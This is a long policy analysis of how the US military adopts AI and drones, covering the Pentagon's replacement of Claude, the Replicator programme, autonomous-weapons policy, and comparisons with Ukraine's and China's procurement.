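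The Pentagon concluded that it should never again depend on one model. Michael called that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind. In May, the Pentagon approved eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business. Roslyn Layton, who lists them in a commentary for Federal News Network, thinks that being able to switch suppliers gives the Pentagon bargaining power it has lacked for decades. But Layton expects only OpenAI and Google to supply frontier models, and the others mainly to provide chips, connections, cloud services or open-weight models.

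The military can run an open-weight model on its own computers without the developer's help, because the developer publishes the trained parameters. Sankar listed one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron, among the replacements for Claude, according to Clubic's French report *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Open-weight models come closest to letting the military operate without a supplier's continuing consent, though it would still need the developer for the next version.

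Trump also made the Pentagon's terms harder to negotiate. His June memorandum on AI orders officials to end contracts with companies that limit how the department uses their technology. War on the Rocks objects that this favours suppliers that set few limits, when the Pentagon can't independently check what they deliver.

### What keeps AI companies out of defence work

Research from before the dispute suggests that paperwork does more than ethics to keep AI companies away from the military, although the dispute might give the opposite impression. For his doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI companies of different sizes, with varying experience of defence work. He then interviewed some of them about the reasons for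 their answers. He also asked about ethics, including how comfortable they were with lethal uses of their technology.

Bowne found that AI companies regard the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which he counts among the most significant obstacles. The companies wanted contracts quickly, with terms they could negotiate and change as the work went on. They disliked fixed requirements and regulations with no equivalent in commercial business. He recommends greater use of other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. His method is good at showing what companies say they want, but it can't show how many would have signed under different rules.

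Anthropic had already overcome most of the obstacles Bowne describes, including the vetting. Its dispute with the Pentagon was over a term that Hegseth had made non-negotiable, and the companies Bowne describes valued being able to negotiate. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). That risk could well deter a company that has never worked for the military. It did not deter the eight companies that won approval two months after the ban, and the J2 start-ups stopped using Claude but kept their defence contracts.

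### How much power a supplier has

The dispute may show that a private company's terms can stall the military's use of AI. Claude never reached GenAI.mil, and engineers spent seven months replacing it elsewhere, mostly after the war in Iran had begun. Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. The threat to its other business was more serious, since Anthropic told Lin that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

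Yet the restrictions seem to have hindered military operations very little. Central Command used Claude for its opening strikes on Iran while the restrictions were in force. Michael cited one occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but he identified no attempt to stop it. Most of the disruption came from the decision to ban Anthropic. The Pentagon can answer that it was better to change supplier early than to discover during a battle that the contract forbade something it needed to do.

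The record better supports the view that a large buyer can replace a supplier within months and keep using the old product until the new one is ready. The Pentagon could do this because several companies had models of similar quality and were willing to accept its terms. It would be much harder if one company were far ahead. Officials already made allowances for Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency began using it in the spring, and Michael said in May that it was "a separate national security moment", to be handled across the whole government. If only one company had superintelligence, it would be in a far stronger position than Anthropic was in 2026, and the government might use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had already threatened to do.

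## The Replicator drone programme and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, but in two years its Replicator programme is known to have delivered only hundreds of the several thousand drones it promised. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. The programme was meant to give the armed forces "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere. The systems had to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

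### What Replicator delivered

The Pentagon took less than four months to complete Replicator's early stages, confirming what commanders needed and choosing systems to meet that need. This normally takes one to two years. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, explains that officials confirmed a need together on a secure call instead of sending a memo from one office to the next.

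| Date | Event | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Hicks announces Replicator | 0 |
| December 2023 | Hicks approves the first systems | 4 |
| March 2024 | Congress passes the 2024 budget, six months late | 7 |
| May 2024 | The first drones reach military units | 9 |
| June 2025 | Hundreds delivered, thousands more on contract | 22 |
| August 2025 | The deadline passes | 24 |

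Replicator made its first delivery nine months after it was announced, which is very fast for the Pentagon, whose ordinary budget cycle alone takes about two years. Getting from a few drones to thousands was the slow part.

The figure of "hundreds" seems to come mainly from T.S. Allen, who directed the programme's first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies. DefenseScoop (2025) reported his remarks at a public event that August. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also relies on a single former official for its figure. Allen had left in early summer, so some of the thousands on contract may have arrived in the last weeks before the deadline. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified, and Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether Replicator met its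 goal.

The Pentagon's account is more favourable. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, but did not say that they had arrived. In December the admiral who commands American forces in the Pacific called the programme "very much alive" and said his forces were exercising with it. By then the work had moved to a new unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Asia Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the move to delays, rising costs and software trouble. Both accounts could be true, since a large order can be real progress even before the drones reach soldiers.

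### Why so few drones arrived

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy did much to hold it back. The programme had no budget line of its own and used the military services' money, so the services could insist on their existing contracts instead of faster ones. Hicks had presented this arrangement as a way to avoid new bureaucracy.

Hicks and Sherman say they had little choice. Senate appropriators opposed flexible funds for projects that began between budgets, and they wanted the services to run their own programmes. Hicks also hoped that the services would learn from doing the work. As defence secretary, Robert Gates had put surveillance drones under a central task force, which helped troops in Iraq and Afghanistan but left the services' buying offices much as they were. The argument is reasonable, but their approach left the money with the organisations whose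 habits Hicks was trying to change.

The budget process then made things worse. Replicator was to cost about $1 billion over two years, half of it in the 2025 budget, but Congress never passed a regular defence budget for 2025. A law passed in July 2025 included $500 million that seems to have been meant for the same purpose. If so, half the money arrived less than two months before the deadline.

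A committee of the services chose the aircraft. According to Steckler, most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. They cost roughly $100,000 each, against less than $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine, where the Switchblade had struggled because its early testing hadn't prepared it for heavy jamming. Steckler suggests that the officers who made the choice may have lacked technical expertise. But the price does not explain the small number delivered. A senator wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had spent $500 million, which would have bought

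$500,000,000 / $100,000 = 5,000

Switchblades. Some of the money went on other drones, boats and software, and some presumably paid for drones that the factories hadn't finished.

The Switchblade was also needlessly hard to manage, because one office was responsible for the aircraft and another for its warhead. Other obstacles surprised even the organisers. The Defense Innovation Unit had never had the authority to classify information, so another office had to write Replicator's secrecy rules, which were not ready until spring 2024.

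When the drones did arrive, units had no doctrine for fighting with them. Steckler also blames the weak American drone industry for the low output.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. Hicks and Sherman say the programme was on track when they left in January 2025, which would mean any failure happened under the next administration. However, most of the causes that Steckler's officials describe date from before then. Both sides have reputations to protect, but the missing budget line and the late budgets are on the public record.

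### The Shadow and LUCAS

In Iraq, a US Army brigade that paired drones with Apache attack helicopters raised its rate of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%, according to its commander. In 2014 the Army began to put Apaches and the RQ-7 Shadow drone under a single command. It chose the Shadow because the drone was familiar and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit.

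The two aircraft were a poor match. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle. Pilots who were already busy had to watch a second set of sensors and fix the link when it failed. Crews soon realised that the pairing did not make them more effective, and some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army nevertheless kept the programme for 11 years, until 2025, and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army was still publishing papers that praised it.

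Steckler served in one of these squadrons. The Army named it the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. He thinks the Army persisted because it promoted officers who reported success and gave junior leaders no good way to report failure. This is one veteran's view, but other soldiers he interviewed support it. One former operator said that infantry units had valued the Shadow as a scout, while aviators considered it "just a liability".

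The Navy has had similar trouble. It spent years planning a drone that could attack targets from an aircraft carrier, then changed the project to a refuelling aircraft. Hicks and Sherman concede that this may have been the wisest choice, but many people in defence blame cultural resistance. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* reports that GAO auditors later interviewed 200 defence officials and found that the Navy neglected unmanned systems when crewed ships and aircraft took priority. The Navy agreed with the findings.

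LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, went from a $30 million contract to combat in less than a year. American forces had a squadron of the drones at a base in the Middle East by late November 2025, a few months after the contract. The design was already proven, and LUCAS flies one way and destroys itself, much like a missile, so no pilot had to learn to work with it in a cockpit.

Steckler concludes that the Pentagon should give more contracts to small, specialised companies. One success doesn't show that this would work in general, and he notes that nobody knows how many LUCAS drones the company could build. An earlier case suggests that the proven design mattered more than the type of company. Gates bought tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and casualties were about 75% lower among troops riding in them than among those in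 ordinary Humvees. GAO credited proven technology, minimal requirements, and building and testing the vehicles at the same time. The programme's Marine Corps manager added that it had constant support from senior leaders and an almost unlimited budget, which most programmes can't expect.

Physical equipment can therefore spread quickly through the US military if it already works and somebody powerful will pay for it. Replicator had the support of senior leaders, but it was buying newer technology with much less money.

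### Drone Dominance and the supply of parts

In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the services to buy small drones in large numbers. He admitted in his memorandum that American units lacked the small, lethal drones that modern war requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*. Under the resulting Drone Dominance programme, companies compete for more than $1 billion in contracts.

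SkyFall, a Ukrainian company, won the first phase of a major Pentagon competition with a British partner. Its drone scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entry, on tests that included ease of use and speed of production. Jammers can't affect the long fibre-optic cable that connects the drone to its pilot, so it doesn't need AI to overcome jamming.

A Pentagon release, repeated in *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), says that Drone Dominance delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran. That would be more than Replicator is known to have delivered, but the release doesn't say what the systems were or how many were used.

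The Army's plans are much larger. In November 2025 its secretary said that it would try to buy at least a million drones in two to three years. Over three years, that requires

1,000,000 / (3 × 365) ≈ 913 a day

Between the first deliveries in May 2024 and Allen's departure about 400 days later, Replicator delivered fewer than 1,000 drones, or at most two and a half a day. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because most of the Army's drones would be simpler and cheaper than Switchblades, but the factories would still have to grow enormously.

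The United States and its allies lead in the advanced chips that run AI on a drone, but American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. China may also soon dominate the market for the simpler chips that control flight and communications. American law limits the use of Chinese parts in weapons, though many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One manufacturer told Steckler that the limits make drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States, which sounds like an exaggeration. Labour is also more expensive there, as one Ukrainian manufacturer pays workers $500 a month and a comparable American worker earns about ten times as much.

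The AI boom has worsened a shortage of large engines. Companies that build unmanned ships need these engines from manufacturers such as Caterpillar, and builders of AI data centres need the same engines for their generators.

### Limits in the air and in the unit

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can use only the computer it carries. Large AI models need more electricity and computing power than a small drone can supply. Models that can reason about what a camera sees, for example whether a tank is already destroyed, run too slowly on such hardware. A drone navigates better with several sensors, but each one adds weight and drains the battery. An unmanned jet has room for all this equipment, and Steckler expects the military may end up with a few large autonomous aircraft and a great many small drones that people still steer.

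Jamming is the main reason to want autonomy, because it can block both the pilot's signal and GPS. Some drones can already continue towards a target that the pilot chose before the link failed, as some American missiles have done for decades. Navigating without GPS is harder. A drone can compare its camera images with stored satellite pictures, but this works best at high altitude. Small drones fly low, where the view looks different and nobody has a matching set of pictures.

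Better models also need data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and it still employs people to help the cars remotely in situations the software can't handle. No military has a comparable record of the places where it might fight, and an enemy will try to make its forces look unfamiliar. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The US military also fails to collect or organise much of the data it could use. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said that the fleet captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produced. Fixing this would depend more on storage and staff than on scientific advances.

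The military also needs people to operate the drones. Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot takes about three months to become even minimally effective, far longer than the Army's three-week course. More autonomy would shorten the training, but the military would still have to charge the batteries, keep the drones from colliding with helicopters and artillery shells, and stop one unit's jammers from bringing down another unit's drones. An executive at a company that makes unmanned ships asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into an engine intake and there is no crew aboard to clean it out.

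Equipment like this also needs approvals that a chatbot doesn't. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order about weapons for shooting down drones. Four kinds of approval had been delaying these weapons: permission to connect to military networks, the use of radio frequencies, weapons safety and legal review. A language model on GenAI.mil needs the network permission, but not the radio frequency or weapons safety approvals. Hegseth's memorandum says that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which is a stricter standard than counting the drones delivered.

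Commanders may still refuse to use what they receive, like the Navy captain who postponed an AI update off Yemen and the officers who left their Shadows behind. The officers with the Shadows were probably right, so more trust isn't always better. Commanders also lack rules for some of the decisions a machine might make. A crew under attack may fire back without the usual approvals, but no American rules of engagement establish whether an autonomous drone can act in self-defence.

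### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in November 2012 and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (Federation of American Scientists). This definition covers a drone that searches a valley and picks out a tank on its own, but not one that flies on towards a tank its pilot has chosen.

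*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's current public text, sets policy for "developing and using" autonomous functions in weapons, which implies that it does not ban them. When the department announced the text, Hicks said the department was committed to using such weapons responsibly and lawfully.

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls this wording deliberately loose, since people can disagree about what is appropriate. The rule does not clearly require a person to approve each shot, and a commander might satisfy it by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

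The directive also normally requires autonomous weapons to pass reviews by senior officials. The 2023 version added a flowchart of the decisions and a working group to guide programmes through them, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The changes may have made approval easier, because developers could see what they had to do. The directive probably had little effect on Replicator's numbers. Most drones still depend heavily on a pilot, and the officials who explained the shortfall to Steckler don't seem to have blamed the directive.

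On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The order was in the same memorandum that gave the Pentagon a month to deploy new AI models. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the update was meant to keep pace with AI. It was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new text since. A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, warning that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and allies and asking what safeguards would apply if the changes shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego 2026).

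CSIS wants the revision to cover software as well as drones. If a program combines sensor data and selects the target and timing of a strike, the missile itself may be ordinary. A definition that covers only the missile would leave out the software that made those choices.

The military's targeting doctrine has already moved towards more autonomy. A version approved in April 2026 without public announcement foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a person currently starts each action. It also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. It does not authorise these systems, and the Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

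### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, saying that war was changing faster than the process that supports it. A four-star officer is to lead the command, which will bring together the military's scattered drone projects. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

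A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Several of its plans address problems that Replicator had.

| Replicator's problem | Plan | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No budget line | A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own | The bill isn't law |
| Selection by a committee of the services | Competitions, exercises and combat results decide what to buy | Project Agincourt has given no date for operational testing |
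| Responsibility split between offices | One office oversees drone projects across the department | The services keep most of the money |
| Thin supply chains | Larger orders, including from foreign companies | Chinese parts remain hard to replace |
| No new doctrine | New careers for robotics specialists and new Army units | The work has only begun |

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which the project's leaders describe their plans for selection. They write that the new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. That is the right test, and Replicator's public delivery figures couldn't have shown whether its systems met it.

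Trump can create the command without Congress's approval, though he must notify Congress within 60 days and the Senate must confirm the commander. The special powers over budgets and buying that Hegseth wants may require a new law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The November memorandum says Hegseth can delegate whatever authority he already has if Congress doesn't pass one. The command might then depend on the military services for money, as Replicator did.

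Frequent reorganisation is also a risk. The Defense Innovation Unit coordinated Replicator until 2025, when the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth put both under a new office for unmanned systems in mid-2026. The four-star command he announced would be the fourth organisation to lead this work in just over four years. Even if each change was sensible, new leaders have to learn what the previous ones knew, and companies have to find out again who is buying.

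### Which limits better AI would remove

Better AI would help drones most with seeing and navigating. If a small drone could recognise a disguised vehicle and find its way without GPS, jamming would matter much less, pilots would need less training and one person could control more drones. But the model would have to run on the drone, because a superintelligence in a data centre can't steer a drone whose radio link is jammed. It might, though, design a model small enough to run on board.

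AI could also speed up some of the paperwork. The Defense Innovation Unit already has a project, Spectrum Strike, that uses AI to coordinate and approve the use of radio frequencies. Similar software might help keep drones and aircraft apart in crowded airspace.

Testing could become harder as drones make more decisions themselves. A pilot can correct a drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, but a drone that chooses its own targets has to be right without help. The military therefore needs more evidence that such a drone is reliable, and cuts to the Pentagon's testing office have left fewer people to gather it. Commanders would presumably come to trust a drone after it had repeatedly succeeded in realistic exercises.

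AI would have the least immediate effect on the supply of motors, batteries and engines. It might eventually design motors that need no Chinese minerals, or factories that need few workers, but companies would still have to build those factories. How quickly an advance in AI reached the battlefield would therefore depend partly on how many suitable drones the military already owned. If the Army had its million drones by late 2028, and they carried good enough processors, it could install a better model through a software update once the model had passed testing. If it had only hundreds, most units would have to wait for factories to make more.

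## Adoption in Ukraine and China

Ukraine often approves a new drone for use at the front within two weeks. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, approval took one to two years. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), often give suppliers of AI software only three to six months to deliver. Comparing both countries with the United States helps distinguish delays caused by American rules from delays that any military would face.

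### How Ukraine cut its approval time

Under Ukraine's old procedure, a weapon went through factory tests and state trials, and then a military commission compared it with the original requirement. It received a NATO stock number and a permit called approval for operation only after these steps. Since the invasion, the government has required little more than the permit, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. The manufacturer submits five documents, including its test results, to a defence ministry commission.

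In 2024 the government cut the official time for this review from 20 days to 10, but it can still take three months. Drones and electronic warfare equipment have a quicker route, in which a directorate of the General Staff runs the tests and issues the approval itself. These approvals last only until the war ends, and officials expect all the weapons to go through the full procedure afterwards.

Approval is the best-known part of the change, but Bondar's figures show that other stages shrank by more.

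| Stage | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | 3 to 6 months | weeks to a few months |
| Design and prototype | 3 to 20 years | a few weeks to 6 months |
| Approval | 1 to 2 years | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Contract | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 12 months |

The old stages add up to between about seven and 28 years. If "a few months" means three, the slowest case under the new system takes

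3 + 6 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 30 months

which is less than half the fastest case under the old one. Faster approval by itself would have saved two years at most.

Most of the rest came from buying what private companies had already designed. Before 2022, a state conglomerate that Ukraine had inherited from the Soviet Union made nearly all of the country's weapons. In 2020, about a fifth of the conglomerate's research projects had been running for at least 20 years, and government sources told CSIS that many of these were little more than vehicles for corruption. Ukraine now has about 500 defence companies, most of them founded since the invasion. The United States can't repeat that gain, because it has bought from private companies all along. It could still buy more from new ones, as Bondar recommends. Companies backed by venture capital won less than 1% of the Pentagon's $411 billion in contracts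 in 2023.

### Units that buy their own drones

Ukrainian units can buy some equipment without waiting for the annual procurement plan, from a list that their own commander approves. In December 2024 the government also began sending money for drones straight to units, and set aside $650 million for the next 11 months. Local councils can pay for drones too. By contrast, the American officer with the helicopter software in the earlier example waited 26 months for money. Even the US combatant commands control only about 0.7% of the defence budget.

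This buying takes place alongside the older central system. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* describes a parallel system with centralised and decentralised routes, which replaced much of the informal work volunteers had been doing.

Once a drone reaches the front, its users do much of the testing that used to happen in state trials. Manufacturers put QR codes on their drones so that soldiers with a problem can reach the company's support team, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Engineers sometimes work close to the front and change designs there. If a drone doesn't improve, units stop ordering it.

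This is a good way to test cheap drones, because units use thousands of them and a failure is obvious within minutes, but it works poorly for software whose mistakes are rare or hard to see. A soldier scanning a QR code would not have discovered that the American target database listed a school in Minab as a military site. Even with drones, soldiers find the faults in combat, where some of them die. Direct buying also makes favouritism harder to detect, because most purchases go through negotiation instead of open auctions.

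### Whether war was the cause

Ukraine's procurement stayed slow through eight years of fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas before 2022, so war alone does not explain its later speed. Between 2014 and 2020, the procurement system met only 13% of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment. Volunteers and small companies were building drones by then, but the old institutions kept most of this work from spreading. Soldiers later told Bondar that private companies' ideas often went beyond anything the military had imagined.

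A limited war therefore wasn't enough to remove most barriers, which supports Steckler's view that this takes a threat to a country's survival. But *Learning from Ukraine’s Adaptive Governance in the Defence Sector* (2026), published by the London School of Economics, traces Ukraine's ability to adapt back to the co-operation between officials, soldiers, companies and citizens that developed after 2014. If that is right, the years before 2022 helped, and a country that started building such co-operation only when a major war began would adapt more slowly than Ukraine did.

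Fast adoption doesn't always need a war. In early 2025 the Swedish Air Force, the country's procurement agency and the manufacturer Saab developed and evaluated a system for shooting down drones, called Loke, in 84 days. Defense One (2026) reports that they reused proven components and had explicit permission to depart from the standard process. Loke then spent about six months protecting a NATO air base in Poland. It was a fairly simple system, like the American LUCAS drone, which was also made from proven components.

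### How much AI guidance helps

The usual AI guidance module in Ukraine keeps a drone flying toward the target its pilot chose, even after jamming cuts the link between them. Steckler reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells such a module for $300 per drone. Steckler also cites a CSIS finding from March 2025 that AI raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

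Suppose that a basic drone costs $500 and take the middle of each range. The cost of getting one drone to its target falls from

$500 / 0.15 ≈ $3,300

to

($500 + $300) / 0.75 ≈ $1,070

The module would still pay for itself if it only doubled the success rate, to 30%, because the cost would then be about $2,700. Its value therefore doesn't depend on the exact figures, which are rough. Bondar's procurement report gives a smaller improvement, from about 20% to "as high as" 70%, and doesn't say how many flights the figures cover. Both sets of figures come from CSIS, so they don't independently confirm each other. The software helps most when the pilot is inexperienced or the jamming is heavy. Reaching a target also doesn't always mean destroying it, and Steckler notes that the strikes are still not very precise.

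Ukraine has since begun to test AI guidance more formally. In large trials run by the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. The ministry said in September 2026 that the number of AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold during the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. No starting number is given, so AI-guided strikes could still be a small share of the total.

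### What the war did not speed up

A former Ukrainian defence minister said in September that drones now account for about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). People still fly nearly all of these drones. Steckler found that every unmanned system in Ukraine needs at least one pilot, and often a crew. The head of The Fourth Law, who would profit from drone swarms, said in January 2026 that progress on them was overstated. In August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who analyses lessons for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider that humans are still closely involved in operating every system at the front (interview summarised by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency).

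One reason is the risk of mistakes. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gave the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own, develops an error on the way and threatens civilians or its own side. He expects operators to remain in the short and medium term. Ukraine has had strong reasons to automate during more than four years of a war for survival, with millions of drones and constant jamming. It still relies on pilots, which suggests that the remaining obstacles are technical and that American bureaucracy is not the main reason US drones are not fully autonomous.

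Ukraine's manufacturers also depend on foreign parts, many of them Chinese, and a new approval rule can't replace the suppliers. Bondar reports that manufacturers struggle to obtain components in large quantities, although making more at home has reduced some delays.

Complex weapons took longer as well. The United States backed F-16 training for Ukrainian pilots in May 2023, but the first jets arrived only in the summer of 2024. Part of the delay was political, since Western governments took months to agree on the transfer. The rest was spent training pilots and mechanics and preparing air bases for an unfamiliar aircraft. The F-16 had been in service since the 1970s, so none of the delay came from inventing or testing it.

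### What the Chinese military buys

The best public evidence on China comes from procurement notices collected by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two, 243 were companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

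| Type of supplier | Value of contracts | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Other companies | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The other companies won the most contracts, 764 in all, but the large state-owned companies won the most valuable ones. The largest winner was China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and command systems. The most successful of the newer suppliers was iFlytek Digital, whose 20 contracts included translation software and a decision-support tool. So the PLA, roughly like the Pentagon, has opened its market to commercial AI companies without displacing its traditional suppliers.

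Spending seems to be growing. The PLA published 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, but it used a different sample, so comparing its total with the later ones doesn't give a reliable growth rate. The awards with a published value totaled only $535.5 million over two years. These figures exclude classified contracts, which probably cover the most important systems.

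There is clearer evidence of what the PLA asks for than of what it receives. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests to industry from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to find American ships and submarines, interfere with satellites, produce deepfakes and advise commanders. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the projects were small and had to be finished within three to six months of signing, which suggests that the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail.

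That resembles Ukraine's approach, except that many Chinese requests require a bidder to have been in business for at least three years. Such a rule would have excluded most of Ukraine's new defence companies when Ukraine needed them. The PLA does make exceptions, since it was asking for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023, before the end of 2024.

Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure adoption. A request shows that someone in the PLA wants a tool, and an award shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it. Most of this evidence is about the pilot stage or earlier in the five stages of uptake.

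### Data, trust and the missing commanders

Chinese experts have described obstacles to military AI that would be familiar to their American counterparts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on these obstacles. PLA members or people at its academies wrote 20 of them. Authors at a naval academy complained that officers still record some military data on paper and seldom digitise it, so other parts of the PLA can't use it to train their systems. Other authors worried that nobody could explain an AI's recommendations, that enemies might corrupt its training data, and that the PLA's testing standards were too weak.

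Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Their articles are at least four years old and predate recent language models, so they are better evidence of organisational problems than of what Chinese AI can do. Censorship may also have removed the harshest criticism.

China's lack of combat experience is harder to fix. It has not fought a war for more than four decades, and several authors fear that data from exercises will not prepare an AI for real combat. Ukraine produces combat data every day, and the United States gained a great deal of it from the conflict with Iran.

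Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants AI decision-support systems partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. The leadership has made that problem worse. By January 2026, purges had removed five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and the only professional officer left has never commanded troops in the field, according to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. UNIAN's summary of Lim's article repeats an estimate that only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts have a permanent holder.

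Articles in the PLA's official newspaper nevertheless say that commanders must make the final decision. Lim counted 45 articles that said this in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI also grew, from 967 to 2,513, so the share that stated the principle rose only from about 5% to 6%. These are keyword counts from a newspaper that prints what the leadership approves, so they show what the PLA is willing to say in public. Officers may use the software quite differently in a war.

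Lim worries more that frightened officers will exaggerate how ready their units are, and that AI will then turn their false reports into convincing assessments. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described a similar case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had a system called VRYAN that was meant to warn of a surprise American attack. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they supplied, so they filled the system with worthless reports. A better model might detect some inconsistencies in such reports, but it couldn't recover facts that nobody had reported.

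### Commercial models in the PLA

The PLA can use China's open-weight models without the kind of dispute that kept Claude off GenAI.mil. In October 2024, a procurement notice called for models from the Chinese company Zhipu on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and called for it to support "intelligent attack".

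These records appear in a report by two US House committees, described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees did not identify any live operation that used DeepSeek. However, the office-network request shows that the PLA was seeking general-purpose models for routine work more than a year before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil.

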